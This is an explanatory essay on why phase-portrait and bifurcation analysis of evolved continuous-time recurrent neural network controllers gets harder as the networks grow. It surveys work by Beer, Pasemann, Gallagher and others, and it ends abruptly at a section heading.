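# Why phase-portrait and bifurcation analysis becomes intractable as evolved neural networks grow

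## Evolved networks, phase portraits and the argument that the method does not scale

Phase-portrait analysis explains how a system changes over time by working out where each of its possible states leads. Bifurcation analysis involves varying the constants in the system's equations to find the values at which the pattern of motion changes qualitatively. In the 1990s, researchers began applying both methods to small neural networks that control simulated animals and robots, and they fully explained the very smallest ones. People disagree about whether anything similar is possible for larger networks, and some of the doubters work in the field.

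The networks come from artificial evolution, a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. A computer holds a population of candidate controllers, each encoded as a string of characters. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993), the string sets the neurons' properties, their connections and their number. An evaluation function scores each controller on how well the robot performs. High scorers breed more often, and their offspring combine the strings of two parents and pick up random mutations. In one set of experiments, a simulated two-wheeled robot started near the wall of a round arena and scored points for time spent close to the centre. Husbands and colleagues ran populations of 100 controllers for 100 generations. The evaluation function had no term for vision, yet robots with two crude light sensors evolved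 to use them to drive almost straight to the centre and circle there.

Because nobody designed that mechanism, researchers have to work it out by analysing the finished network, much as a biologist would. Husbands and colleagues did this for several of their networks, using both mathematics and recordings of neuron activity.

### The network and its state space

Husbands and colleagues used a noisy neuron model of their own. The usual evolved controller is simpler to write down: the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that connections may form loops, so activity can keep circulating after the input that started it has gone. Each neuron i obeys the equation

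τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + S(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + uᵢ)

xᵢ is the neuron's output, a number between 0 and 1 that neuroscientists interpret as an average firing rate. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The self-weight wᵢᵢ is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself. S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output moves towards the current value of S, and it moves faster when the time constant τᵢ is smaller.

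The remaining term, uᵢ, is the net input, which is the neuron's bias plus any external input. Beer and Daniels (2010), in *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, point out that the bias and the external input affect the dynamics only through this sum. A neuron with a bias of −5 and a steady input of 2 behaves exactly like one with a bias of −3 and no input, so changing the input has the same effect as changing the bias parameter.

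A continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) with N neurons has N time constants, N biases and N² weights, which makes 3 parameters for one neuron, 24 for four and 120 for ten. Mathematicians have proved that CTRNNs with enough neurons can approximate any smooth dynamics. This makes them convenient to evolve, but it also means that any explanation of how a given network behaves has to come from its particular parameters, not from the fact that it is a CTRNN.

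As long as the net inputs stay constant, the N outputs at one moment determine everything the network will do next. These outputs are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional state space, and the point traces a trajectory over time. A phase portrait is a drawing of enough trajectories to show where all the rest go. An equilibrium is a state in which no output changes. A cycle is a closed loop that the state travels round forever, and two neurons with suitable weights can produce one if the first excites the second and the second inhibits the first. Equilibria and cycles are limit sets, which are sets of states that trajectories approach in the long run. Networks of three or more neurons can also have chaotic limit sets. An attractor is a limit set that all nearby trajectories approach, and its basin is the set of states that lead to it.

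An equilibrium is an attractor if the state returns to it after any small disturbance. Close to an equilibrium the flow is almost linear and is described by an N × N matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the effect of a small change in one output on the speed at which another changes. For a CTRNN the entry in row i and column j is wᵢⱼxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/τᵢ, with an extra −1/τᵢ on the diagonal. The real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the growth rates of small disturbances. If all of them are negative, every small disturbance dies away and the equilibrium is stable. If even one is positive, some disturbances grow. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the state spirals.

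Small parameter changes usually shift the equilibria only slightly. At a bifurcation, a feature such as an equilibrium or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability. In a saddle-node bifurcation, two equilibria meet and disappear as a real eigenvalue reaches zero. In a Hopf bifurcation, the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues passes through zero, and a cycle emerges around the equilibrium or shrinks onto it.

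### One neuron, completely explained

With a single neuron, the equation reduces to τ dx/dt = −x + S(wx + u), and the state space is the line from 0 to 1. If the self-weight w is 6 and the net input u is −3, an equilibrium must satisfy x = S(6x − 3). One solution is x = 0.50, because S(0) is one half, and solving numerically gives two more near 0.07 and 0.93.

The flow between the equilibria is easy to check by hand. At an output of 0.6, S gives about 0.65, so the output rises. At 0.4, S gives about 0.35, so it falls. Outputs that start above 0.50 therefore settle at 0.93, and those that start below it settle at 0.07. The Jacobian is a single number, (6x(1 − x) − 1)/τ, which is +0.5/τ at the middle equilibrium and about −0.6/τ at the outer two. The phase portrait thus consists of two attractors and their basins, separated by an unstable equilibrium, so the neuron acts as a one-bit memory.

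Now let the net input vary. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives

u = ln(x/(1 − x)) − 6x

so each output is an equilibrium for exactly one net input. As x runs from 0 to 1 the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again. It turns where x(1 − x) = 1/6, at outputs of about 0.21 and 0.79, and the net inputs at those two points are about −2.585 and −3.415. Between these values the neuron has three equilibria, two of them stable. Outside them it has one.

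Suppose the net input rises slowly from −4. The output climbs from about 0.02 to 0.21 as the net input reaches −2.585, where the lower stable equilibrium meets the unstable one. Both vanish, and the output jumps to about 0.96. If the net input then returns to −3, the output stays high; it drops only when the net input falls below −3.415. This effect is called hysteresis, and it also keeps a thermostat from switching rapidly on and off.

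Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined elementary analysis of this sort with numerical work, and for one neuron the result is a complete chart. For a general self-weight w the turning points lie where x(1 − x) = 1/w. Since x(1 − x) never exceeds a quarter, there are no such points when w is below 4. Above 4, the two edges of the range with two stable states have an exact formula, which Beer and Daniels give as

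±2 ln[(√w + √(w − 4))/2] − [w ± √(w(w − 4))]/2

with the upper signs for the left edge and the lower signs for the right. A few values show how the range opens up:

| Self-weight | Left edge (net input) | Right edge (net input) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.000 | −2.000 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.656 | −2.344 | 0.311 |
| 6 | −3.415 | −2.585 | 0.830 |
| 8 | −5.066 | −2.934 | 2.131 |

On a plane with self-weight along one axis and net input along the other, two curves of saddle-node bifurcations meet in a cusp at self-weight 4 and net input −2. The neuron has two stable states inside the wedge between the curves and one outside it.

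The chart provably covers everything about the neuron's dynamics except the time constant, which affects only the speed of the motion. The neuron cannot cycle, because its state moves along a line and could return to its starting point only by passing back through places where the flow runs the other way. It can have at most three equilibria, because the equilibrium curve never has more than two turning points. Anyone who knows the neuron's self-weight and net input can use the chart to tell what it will do from any starting state, and which changes would alter that behavior. Charts for two to four neurons are already much harder to produce and read.

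### The argument from size

The single neuron sets the standard that larger networks are supposed to fail. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a network is to list its limit sets and their basins, and to show how these change with the parameters.
2. That list grows faster than the network does.
3. Changing input keeps altering the list while the network is at work.
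4. Beyond three dimensions nobody can see the result.
5. The method therefore fails for large networks.

A version of this argument comes from evolutionary robotics. Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, wrote that high dimensionality makes it "practically infeasible" to tell whether a robot's complex behaviour comes from its network or from the robot's interaction with its surroundings. They therefore kept the networks small, letting evolution add and delete neurons and connections with probabilities set so that minimal structures tended to emerge. This is a sensible research strategy, but it doesn't help someone who already has a large network and wants to know how it works.

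The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a complete list of a network's limit sets can miss the very behaviour that needs explaining, even in a tiny network. Hülse and colleagues studied a ring-shaped robot that rolls by shifting five arms, each driven by a separate controller with a single output neuron. The arms oscillate, although no controller contains a loop that could generate an oscillation. They oscillate because each motor lags behind its command while its position feeds back to the output neuron through a strong inhibitory connection. A phase portrait would show this cycle only if it included the motor as well as the controller. Beer's *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* makes the more general point that calling something a dynamical system does not yet amount to a scientific theory of it. The limit sets have to be connected to what the animal or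 robot does.

The premise that an explanation must list every attractor may also be too strong. If a robot's network never comes near a certain attractor during the robot's life, omitting that attractor barely weakens the explanation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that searching for fixed points in trained networks recovers a small set of low-dimensional objects, which is some encouragement for analyzing evolved ones.

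How the list grows depends largely on whether the claim concerns the worst network of a given size or the particular network being analysed. Suppose that the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, including its self-weight, add up to less than 4. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so the connections can only shrink the difference between two states, and the network has exactly one equilibrium, to which every state flows. This holds for any number of neurons, so size alone does not make a portrait complicated. A complicated portrait also requires strong connections, and a CTRNN needs those to hold a memory or sustain a rhythm, which is often what evolution selects for.

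The third premise holds even for one neuron. When the neuron with self-weight 6 is resting at 0.07 with a net input of −3, raising the input to −2 gives a phase portrait with a single attractor, at a high output. But the output needs about three time constants to climb past 0.50. If the input returns to −3 after one time constant, the output sinks back to 0.07, and if it returns after five, the output ends up at 0.93. The two phase portraits don't determine which will happen, because the outcome also depends on how long the input stays at −2. Accounting for that duration takes a short extra calculation for one neuron, but it is far from obvious what the calculation should be for many neurons with a constantly changing input.

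The fourth premise concerns human readers more than mathematics. The formula for the wedge's edges contains the same information as the drawing, and a computer can handle a formula with fifty variables. But a person can take in the whole drawing at once and notice things that nobody thought to ask about.

### Three senses of "intractable"

The conclusion that the method "fails" can mean at least three things, and people who call the analysis intractable do not always say which they mean.

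The calculation may require too much computation. Beer and Daniels wanted the probability that a randomly chosen four-neuron network has every neuron stuck fully on or fully off. With the earlier method, calculating this probability required more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals. They then reformulated the problem so that it needed only one-dimensional integrals, which made the calculation practical beyond the smallest cases. This kind of difficulty depends on the method as much as on the network, and a better method can remove it.

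Other difficulties may be harder to overcome. Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, note that neural network verification, which means proving that a network has a given property, is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a manageable time as the problem grows. They add that most verification methods at the time could handle only activation functions made of straight segments, which excludes the smooth curve used in CTRNNs. The NP-completeness result suggests that listing every limit set of a large network may also be hard, but it concerns worst cases, and checking one property is a different task.

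A second possibility is that the calculation is feasible but nobody can prove that the list is complete. One can look for attractors in a larger network by simulating it from many random starting states and recording where each run ends. Suppose 1,000 runs lead to two attractors. If there were a third, with a basin that fills one ten-thousandth of state space, the search would miss it about nine times out of ten. Faster computers would allow more runs, which would make a miss less likely but could not rule it out. For the single neuron, a proof about turning points showed that the list was complete.

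Finally, even a complete, certified list of equilibria may be too long to use. Ten unconnected copies of the neuron with self-weight 6 and net input −3 have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equilibria, of which 1,024 are stable. This is easy to prove, since each neuron has three equilibria, two of them stable. In this case, "ten independent switches" describes the whole list. Once the neurons influence one another, that description is no longer true, and there may be no other short one.

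## How large an evolved network has been explained this way

Mathematical explanations of evolved networks become rare above about five interconnected neurons. Researchers have evolved larger controllers and learned a lot about how some of them work, but mostly by experimenting on the running robot rather than by using phase portraits or bifurcation diagrams.

A neuron count can overstate how hard a network is to analyze. Many controllers have sensory neurons that only pass readings on and motor neurons that only drive the wheels or muscles. The difficulty comes from neurons connected in loops, and a 14-neuron network may have only five of them.

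### Evolving the smallest network that works

Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi (2003), in *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control*, set out to find networks they could analyse. For an obstacle-avoiding robot, they set the probability that evolution would add an internal neuron to zero. That left two inputs, which average the proximity sensors on the robot's left and right, and two output neurons, which drive the wheels. The output neurons update in discrete steps and use the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1, as their activation function. The hyperbolic tangent is steeper than the logistic function, so a single neuron can have two stable states once its self-weight passes 1, rather than the 4 required with the logistic function.

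In the successful networks, each output neuron excites itself and inhibits the other. Pasemann and colleagues then built a simplified version by hand, with self-weights of 2, mutual weights of −3.5 and sensor weights of −7. Sensor readings run from −1, when nothing is near, to 1. In open space both outputs are close to 1 and the robot drives straight ahead.

When the robot enters a dead end, both readings rise together. With these weights, driving straight ahead becomes unstable when the readings pass about −0.41. The network then moves to one of two other stable states, in which the wheels turn in opposite directions and the robot spins. Those states last until the readings fall below about −0.58, so the robot keeps turning after the readings fall below the level that started the turn, which helps it get out. Pasemann and colleagues attributed the escape from sharp corners to this wide hysteresis,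 and the smaller turns at ordinary obstacles to a narrower hysteresis in each neuron's self-connection.

Researchers evolved a controller for a light-seeking robot by keeping an obstacle-avoiding network fixed and evolving additions to it. One solution added a single neuron, which forms a pair with one of the motor neurons. This pair can oscillate or behave chaotically, and recordings from the running robot confirmed that the pair operates in this regime. The robot stays near the light by rocking forwards and backwards, because the fixed part of the network only lets it move at almost full speed.

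Hülse and colleagues applied the same strategy to one leg of a walking machine. The controller has one sensory neuron, three motor neurons and four connections, and the main loop closes only through the leg. One motor neuron has a self-weight above 1, and its hysteresis adds a delay that slows and smooths the step. Even with networks this small, they found it "almost impossible" in most cases to include the robot's interaction with its surroundings in a detailed explanation.

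### Walking circuits and dynamical modules

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, analyzed somewhat larger networks by breaking them into parts. A central pattern generator (CPG) is a circuit that produces a rhythm such as walking. They evolved three populations of CPGs, with three, four and five neurons, and found that circuits with more interneurons produced better walking.

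Their analysis relies on groups of neurons they call dynamical modules. The neurons in a module switch together from one nearly steady state to another while the input from the rest of the circuit stays almost constant, so that input can be treated as a constant term in the module's net input. If two neurons in a five-neuron circuit are switching, the problem is temporarily two-dimensional, and if only one is switching, the chart for a single neuron is enough.

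The walking rhythm then becomes a closed chain of switches. A module rests in a stable state until a switch in another module changes the first module's net input so much that the state disappears or loses stability. The first module then switches too, which destabilises the next, and so on round the cycle. The description is quantitative enough to explain the length of each phase and predict the effects of parameter changes.

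Beer, Chiel and Gallagher decomposed the ten best circuits of each size this way. In many circuits, the modules changed during a single cycle, and relating the neural activity to walking required a separate analysis of the body's mechanics. They also doubted that the approach would work for larger circuits. They saw "no compelling reason" to expect these to split into functional parts unless something else constrained them. Their doubt is reasonable, since selection for walking rewards any circuit that walks well, whether or not it splits into such parts. But they were extrapolating from three sizes, and the decomposition worked at all three.

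### The agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer also evolved agents for a task closer to perception, in which an agent that can only move sideways has to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons that all connect to one another, and two motor neurons. Beer's first paper on the task left open whether such an agent contains anything like a circle detector.

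In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved his own version to find out. He considered a CTRNN with more than two neurons hard to analyse directly, so he began with the agent's behaviour. Swapping a circle for a diamond in mid-fall changed the response only if he did it early enough. The circles were 30 units wide, while the diamonds, with sides of 30 units, were 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. The agent avoided a circle enlarged to 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond shrunk to 30 units wide, which showed that it was measuring width.

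He then gave one sensor at a time the input for the opposite shape from the rest. Only two of the seven sensors mattered much, and their effect came from the gap between their periods of activity. Finally, he slightly disturbed the interneurons at different times. Two of the five were sensitive, and only during a short period that roughly matched the period when the object's shape mattered.

This explains the behaviour well but leaves the mechanism inside the network obscure. Fitzpatrick tried to trace what caused an early difference in one interneuron's activity. After much effort, he could say only that the activity correlated with the object's width, as did the activity of every other interneuron. Every sensory neuron feeds all five interneurons, which also feed one another, so he had no separate path to follow. His analysis was a university course project, however, and Beer soon got further.

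Beer's 2003 paper, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analyses an agent of this type as a single system of network, body and environment. Clark's commentary on that paper, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, singles out a three-dimensional projection as an especially powerful tool. Its axes are the object's height, the agent's horizontal position relative to the object, and the output of interneuron 9. These variables come from the environment, the body and the network respectively. Because all three are handled the same way mathematically, the analyst can plot any combination that looks promising.

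The whole system has 16 state variables, 14 for the neurons and two for the positions, and this projection shows only three. It also covers only one setting of the parameters, unlike the single-neuron chart. Still, in *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, Barandiaran and Chemero called Beer's account the most complete dynamical explanation of a whole brain, body and environment in a simple cognitive task.

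Clark's doubts about scaling up concerned creatures whose judgement and action can conflict, not the number of neurons. He imagined a child playing the same task as a video game, who might make a move, know at once that it was wrong and still be unable to stop herself. Beer's agent has no such conflict, because its behaviour is the only evidence of what it has "decided". Clark suspected that explaining a creature like the child would again require talk of inner representations, which Beer's analysis avoids. *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012) took up the question with agents built for simple categorisation tasks. It looked for internal states that stand in for something else, and found none in the first experiment.

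Beer described his analysis as a "tool for building intuition", and Clark agreed that it succeeds as one. The roboticist Barbara Webb objected that such models matter to biology only if they correspond to real animals. Barandiaran and Chemero later defended the agent on grounds similar to Beer's, as a conceptual model useful for testing and sharpening theories. For that purpose, there is little reason to make the network bigger than the idea requires.

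### How researchers studied larger controllers

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, explained a 15-unit network that steers a robot to the centre of a round arena. They judged that equations for the network's overall action would be difficult or impossible to derive, because its units are noisy and have response curves with sharp corners. Instead, they removed units that had no outgoing connections or stayed idle, and set aside those that dealt only with touch, which left eleven. Switching off the internal noise then made the sequence of events easier to see. The robot makes a tight turn, then a wider one in the opposite direction, and finally spins at the centre. For each phase, they could identify which units were active and what those units excited or inhibited.

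The largest network Gallagher and Beer analyzed in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* has 22 neurons, of which 15 are sensory neurons, four are interneurons and three are motor neurons. The agent walks on a single leg and has to position itself under a falling object. Connections between neurons run in both directions, so even the sensory neurons belong to loops. A fully connected CTRNN of this size would have 528 parameters, but left-right symmetry and missing connections reduce the number to 94.

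Removing neurons one group at a time showed that two motor neurons and the leg's angle sensors make the leg swing. Only five of the 15 proximity sensors respond to objects. When an object reaches an outer sensor, that sensor silences an interneuron that normally keeps the foot up, so the foot comes down and the agent takes a step. When the object reaches the central sensor, that sensor inhibits the leg's motor neurons and the stepping stops.

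The mechanism is clear, but Gallagher and Beer describe it only qualitatively and say they had no space for a rigorous account. They also evolved a network with nearly the same layout for an agent that goes blind as soon as it starts to move, so the network must retain the object's location. They recorded the network's activity but did not explain how it does this.

The controller in Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009), *On the dynamics of active categorisation of different objects shape*, has 48 neurons but only eight state variables, one for each internal neuron. It also has 22 sensory and 18 motor neurons, and it moves a simulated arm and hand that distinguish spheres from ellipsoids by touch. Only the internal neurons connect in loops. The time constants of the other 40 equal the simulation's time step, so at each step they take the value of their current input and retain nothing.

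Tuci and colleagues measured how well the touch readings separated the two shapes, instead of drawing the flow of those eight variables. Their index, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose to about 0.9 halfway through a 400-step trial. Some readings still occurred with both shapes, so the network had to combine evidence over time. They then replaced the readings from an ellipsoid with readings recorded from a sphere. This did no harm when they replaced only the first 300 steps, or fewer than 100 steps at the end. They concluded that the network usually decides between steps 250 and 350, and that the decision is irreversible afterwards.

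*Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) used transfer entropy to analyze networks evolved to catch circles and avoid lines. Transfer entropy measures how much one neuron's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second neuron's own past already predicts. Like removals, kicks and substitutions, it doesn't require a drawing of state space. It can show which parts of a network matter and when, but it doesn't list the attractors or show what the network would do with different weights.

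| Analysis | Neurons (in loops) | Task | Main tools | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasemann and colleagues | 2 and 3, plus inputs (all but the inputs) | Avoiding obstacles, seeking light | Hysteresis analysis, recordings | The dynamics of the robot's exchange with its surroundings |
| Beer, Chiel and Gallagher | 3, 4 and 5 | Walking | Dynamical modules | Whether larger circuits decompose |
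| Fitzpatrick | 14 (5) | Catching circles, avoiding diamonds | Swapped shapes and sensors, kicks | How the interneurons come to differ |
| Beer (2003) | 14 (5) | Catching circles, avoiding diamonds | Dynamical analysis, three-variable projection | How other evolved networks would behave |
| Cliff and colleagues | 15 | Reaching the centre of an arena | Deletions, recordings, noise switched off | Responses to touch; equations for the whole |
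| Gallagher and Beer, walker | 22 (22) | Walking to a falling object | Removals, recordings | A rigorous mathematical account |
| Gallagher and Beer, memory agent | 22 (22) | Catching an object from memory | Recordings | How it stores the location |
| Tuci and colleagues | 48 (8) | Telling shapes apart by touch | Separability index, substitutions | How the internal neurons reach the decision |

### Did the analysis stop because it had to?

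These networks were small largely because researchers chose to keep them small. Pasemann and colleagues ruled out extra neurons in advance, and Beer wanted the simplest agents that would raise an interesting question about cognition. The computing time needed to evolve the networks also limited their size. Each run of the 22-neuron walker took about five days on a 1990s workstation, and Fitzpatrick gave up on evolving an agent for objects of varying size partly because he lacked the computing power. Neither reason is evidence of how hard the finished network would be to analyse, and computing time is now much less of a limit.

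There is also some evidence that the analysis is difficult. Fitzpatrick got stuck at five interneurons, and Gallagher and Beer, who knew the methods as well as anyone, described the dynamics of evolved circuits as usually "subtle and counter-intuitive". But Beer later succeeded with an agent of the same type as Fitzpatrick's, which suggests that skill and persistence matter as well as size. Failed analyses are also less likely to be published, so at every network size the published record probably makes the method look better than it is.

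Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, identified 26 circuits that reliably keep two agents interacting. They too adapted the model to suit the method, replacing an on-off sensor with a continuous one to make bifurcation analysis easier. *Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms* (2024) sorts evolved networks into three classes by the navigation algorithm each uses. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) examines a robot controller with 512 recurrent neurons through two-dimensional projections, but that controller is an "actor network", a term from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't extend the record for evolved networks. No analysis from 2024 to 2026 appears to have examined a substantially larger evolved network the way Beer examined his agent.

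A fair test would be to evolve networks with, say, five, ten and twenty interneurons for the same task and analyze them all with the same tools. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher did this for networks of three, four and five neurons, but nobody seems to have extended the comparison to larger ones.

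## State dimension: what each added neuron does to the phase portrait

Each neuron added to a network adds a state variable. How much harder the phase portrait becomes to work out depends on the connections and on which of several quantities called "dimension" matters for the question.

The state dimension is the number of values needed to specify the network's state at one moment, which for a CTRNN is the number of neurons, N. The effective dimension leaves out neurons stuck fully on or off. The attractor dimension is the dimension of the set of states the network settles onto. It is 0 for a stable equilibrium, 1 for a cycle, and usually a non-integer for a chaotic attractor. Suppose six neurons in a ten-neuron network are stuck and the other four produce a steady rhythm. The state dimension is ten, the effective dimension is four, and the attractor dimension is one. Tracing a loop is enough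 to describe the rhythm, but predicting what follows a large disturbance requires the flow in all four effective dimensions.

### From two neurons to three

With constant net inputs, the state of a two-neuron network moves on a plane, so the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem applies. A trajectory that stays in a bounded region with finitely many equilibria must approach an equilibrium, a cycle, or a closed chain of equilibria joined by paths. CTRNN outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so the motion is always bounded.

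The proof depends on the fact that trajectories cannot cross, since each state has only one future. If a trajectory passes twice through a short line drawn across the flow, the path between the two crossings and the piece of line joining them form a closed loop with an inside and an outside. The trajectory cannot cross its own path, and the flow passes through the line in only one direction, so the trajectory is trapped on one side of the loop. Each later crossing must therefore lie further along the line. Because the line has a finite length, the crossings converge on a single point. Unless there are equilibria in the way, the trajectory is winding onto a cycle.

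In three dimensions, a closed loop does not divide the space into an inside and an outside, so a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path and keep returning to the same neighbourhood without settling into a repeating pattern. This makes chaos possible, in which tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially although the motion stays bounded. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem restricts the kinds of limit set a two-neuron network can have, but for three neurons, a list of every equilibrium and stable cycle can still omit the attractor that the network is on. A chaotic attractor also typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, so a complete list of limit sets would be infinite.

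The theorem applies only to continuous time. The light-seeking controller of Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi updates in discrete steps, so its state can jump across its earlier path, and two neurons are enough for chaos.

### Counting equilibria

N unconnected copies of the neuron with self-weight 6 and net input −3 have 3ᴺ equilibria, 2ᴺ of them stable, as in the earlier example of ten independent switches.

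| Neurons | Equilibria | Stable equilibria | Grid points, ten per axis | Dimension of basin boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 100,000 | 4 |
| 14 | 4,782,969 | 16,384 | 10¹⁴ | 13 |
| 50 | about 7 × 10²³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁰ | 49 |

Beer's circle-catching agent has fourteen neurons, only five of which are interneurons. At that size, only about one equilibrium in 300 is stable. Nearly all the others are saddles, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. The most common saddles have four or five unstable directions, and there are about a million of each kind.

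Unconnected neurons are an artificial case, but adding weak connections does not change the number of equilibria. An equilibrium can vanish only when an eigenvalue of its Jacobian reaches zero, and without connections every eigenvalue is either +0.5/τ or about −0.6/τ. Weak connections therefore shift each equilibrium slightly without removing it. They can't create new ones either, because away from the original equilibria the state's speed stays above some minimum, and weak connections can't reduce it to zero.

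The neuron has three equilibria as long as its net input stays between −3.415 and −2.585, which is 0.415 either side of −3. If the absolute values of the weights it receives from other neurons add up to less than 0.415, those neurons can't push it out of that range. An output above 0.79 then stays above 0.79, and one below 0.21 stays below 0.21. If this holds for every neuron, the network has at least 2ᴺ separate regions that a trajectory can never leave, each with its own attractor. In a fully connected network of fourteen neurons, however, each neuron's thirteen incoming weights would have to average less than 0.032 in absolute value, compared with a self-weight of 6, and there is no evolutionary pressure to keep them that small.

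Stronger connections can shorten the list of stable equilibria. Suppose each of the fourteen neurons inhibits every other with a weight of −1. A neuron that is on, with an output of at least 0.79, then lowers every other neuron's net input to −3.79 or less. That is below the left edge of the range, so no other neuron can stay on. The network therefore has 15 stable equilibria instead of 16,384: one with every neuron off and fourteen with a single neuron on. Because the weights are symmetric, the network has no cycles or chaos.

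Therefore, only certain networks with N neurons have exponentially many equilibria, and others of the same size have far fewer. The inhibitory network was easy to analyze only because all its neurons are alike. With 182 different connection weights, an analyst would have to find out which combinations survive, and might find no rule that explains them.

### Grids and basin boundaries

The obvious way to map a state space is to start a simulation from every point on a grid and record where each one ends. Even a coarse grid, with ten points per axis, requires 10¹⁴ simulations for fourteen neurons. At a million simulations per second, that would take about three years, and twenty neurons would take about three million years.

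Random starting points do much better if the only aim is to find attractors. The unconnected network's 16,384 basins have equal volumes, so about 170,000 random starts should be enough to hit every one, which takes a fraction of a second at the same speed. At fifty neurons, there are so many basins that the same strategy would take more than a thousand years.

The boundaries between basins are harder to record. A surface of dimension N − 1 separates two regions of an N-dimensional space. This is a point on a line, a curve on a plane, and a surface in three dimensions. The boundary usually consists of the states that flow into a saddle with exactly one unstable direction. These states form a surface of dimension N − 1, and a small push to either side sends the network to a different attractor. For a single neuron, the boundary is the point 0.50. In the unconnected fourteen-neuron network,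 the boundaries are fourteen flat 13-dimensional surfaces, one for each neuron, on which that neuron's output equals 0.50. Connections bend these surfaces, which may then have no short formula.

Many questions don't require the whole boundary, though. One simulation is enough to find which basin a particular state belongs to. One can find how far a disturbance in a given direction can go before the network switches attractors by repeatedly halving the interval between a push that leaves the outcome unchanged and one that changes it. Twenty simulations locate a switching point to within a millionth of the original interval, whatever the number of neurons. There may be other switching points in that direction, because a curved boundary can cross the same line several times.

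### Equilibria in large random networks

Unconnected and identical neurons are special cases, so theorists also study what large networks typically do when their connection weights are drawn at random. The standard model resembles a CTRNN, but it has no biases, all its neurons share the same time constant, and its activation function is one like the hyperbolic tangent. The weights have mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, where N is the number of neurons and g is the coupling strength. In very large networks, all activity decays to zero when g is below 1, and the network is chaotic when g is above 1.

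Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, calculated that the average number of equilibria rises from one below that transition to about exp(N(g − 1)²) just above it, where N is the number of neurons and g is the coupling strength. At g = 1.1, the formula gives about 3 equilibria for 100 neurons, 22,000 for 1,000 and 10⁴³ for 10,000.

Wainrib and Touboul start from the Kac-Rice formula, which counts the solutions of a set of equations by integrating over all states. The integral contains the determinant of the Jacobian, which is hard to average over random weights. Close to the transition, however, all the equilibria lie near the state where every neuron is silent, so they use the Jacobian at that state for all of them. Its eigenvalues are spread evenly over a disc of known size, which gives the exponent log g + (1/g² − 1)/2. This is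 close to (g − 1)² when g is close to 1.

The exact rate is in dispute. According to *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (2025), the exponent grows with the cube of the distance from the transition, which would mean far fewer equilibria just past it. The shortcut with the Jacobian may explain the disagreement, because the activation function is less steep at equilibria away from the silent state, and a small error in the exponent becomes a large one after multiplication by N. In both estimates, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

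The average number of equilibria can exceed the number in a typical network, because a few rare networks with enormous numbers of equilibria can pull the average up. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, calculated both numbers for a model in which inhibition dominates and a neuron's output has no upper limit. The exponents of the two counts, measured per neuron, differed only slightly over the range they explored. But these exponents are multiplied by N, so even a slight difference makes the average count exponentially larger than the typical one, and the average is a poor estimate of the count in any particular large network. Past the transition to chaos, a typical network has exponentially many equilibria, all of them saddles. Few of the directions at these saddles are unstable, fewer than 4% in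 one case they examined closely.

A network like this has an enormous number of equilibria but never settles at any of them. Whether they help explain the chaos is still debated. Wainrib and Touboul suggested that trajectories wander from one saddle to the next, which would account for their sensitivity to small disturbances. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) used the Kac-Rice formula to calculate where the equilibria lie as well as how many there are, and *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* describes the equilibria and the motion as confined to separate shells of state space. In the model that Yang and colleagues studied, the equilibria occupy a small region that also contains the chaotic attractor, but the attractor lies away from the most common equilibria. This makes Wainrib and Touboul's explanation less convincing, although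 the equilibria still limit where the motion can go.

This evidence comes from a small literature. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) lists only two earlier works that use the Kac-Rice formula to count the equilibria of random neural networks. The evidence also concerns only networks with random weights, whereas evolution selects networks that do something useful. For example, a network selected for a steady walking rhythm cannot be chaotic while it walks.

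### The dimension of a chaotic attractor

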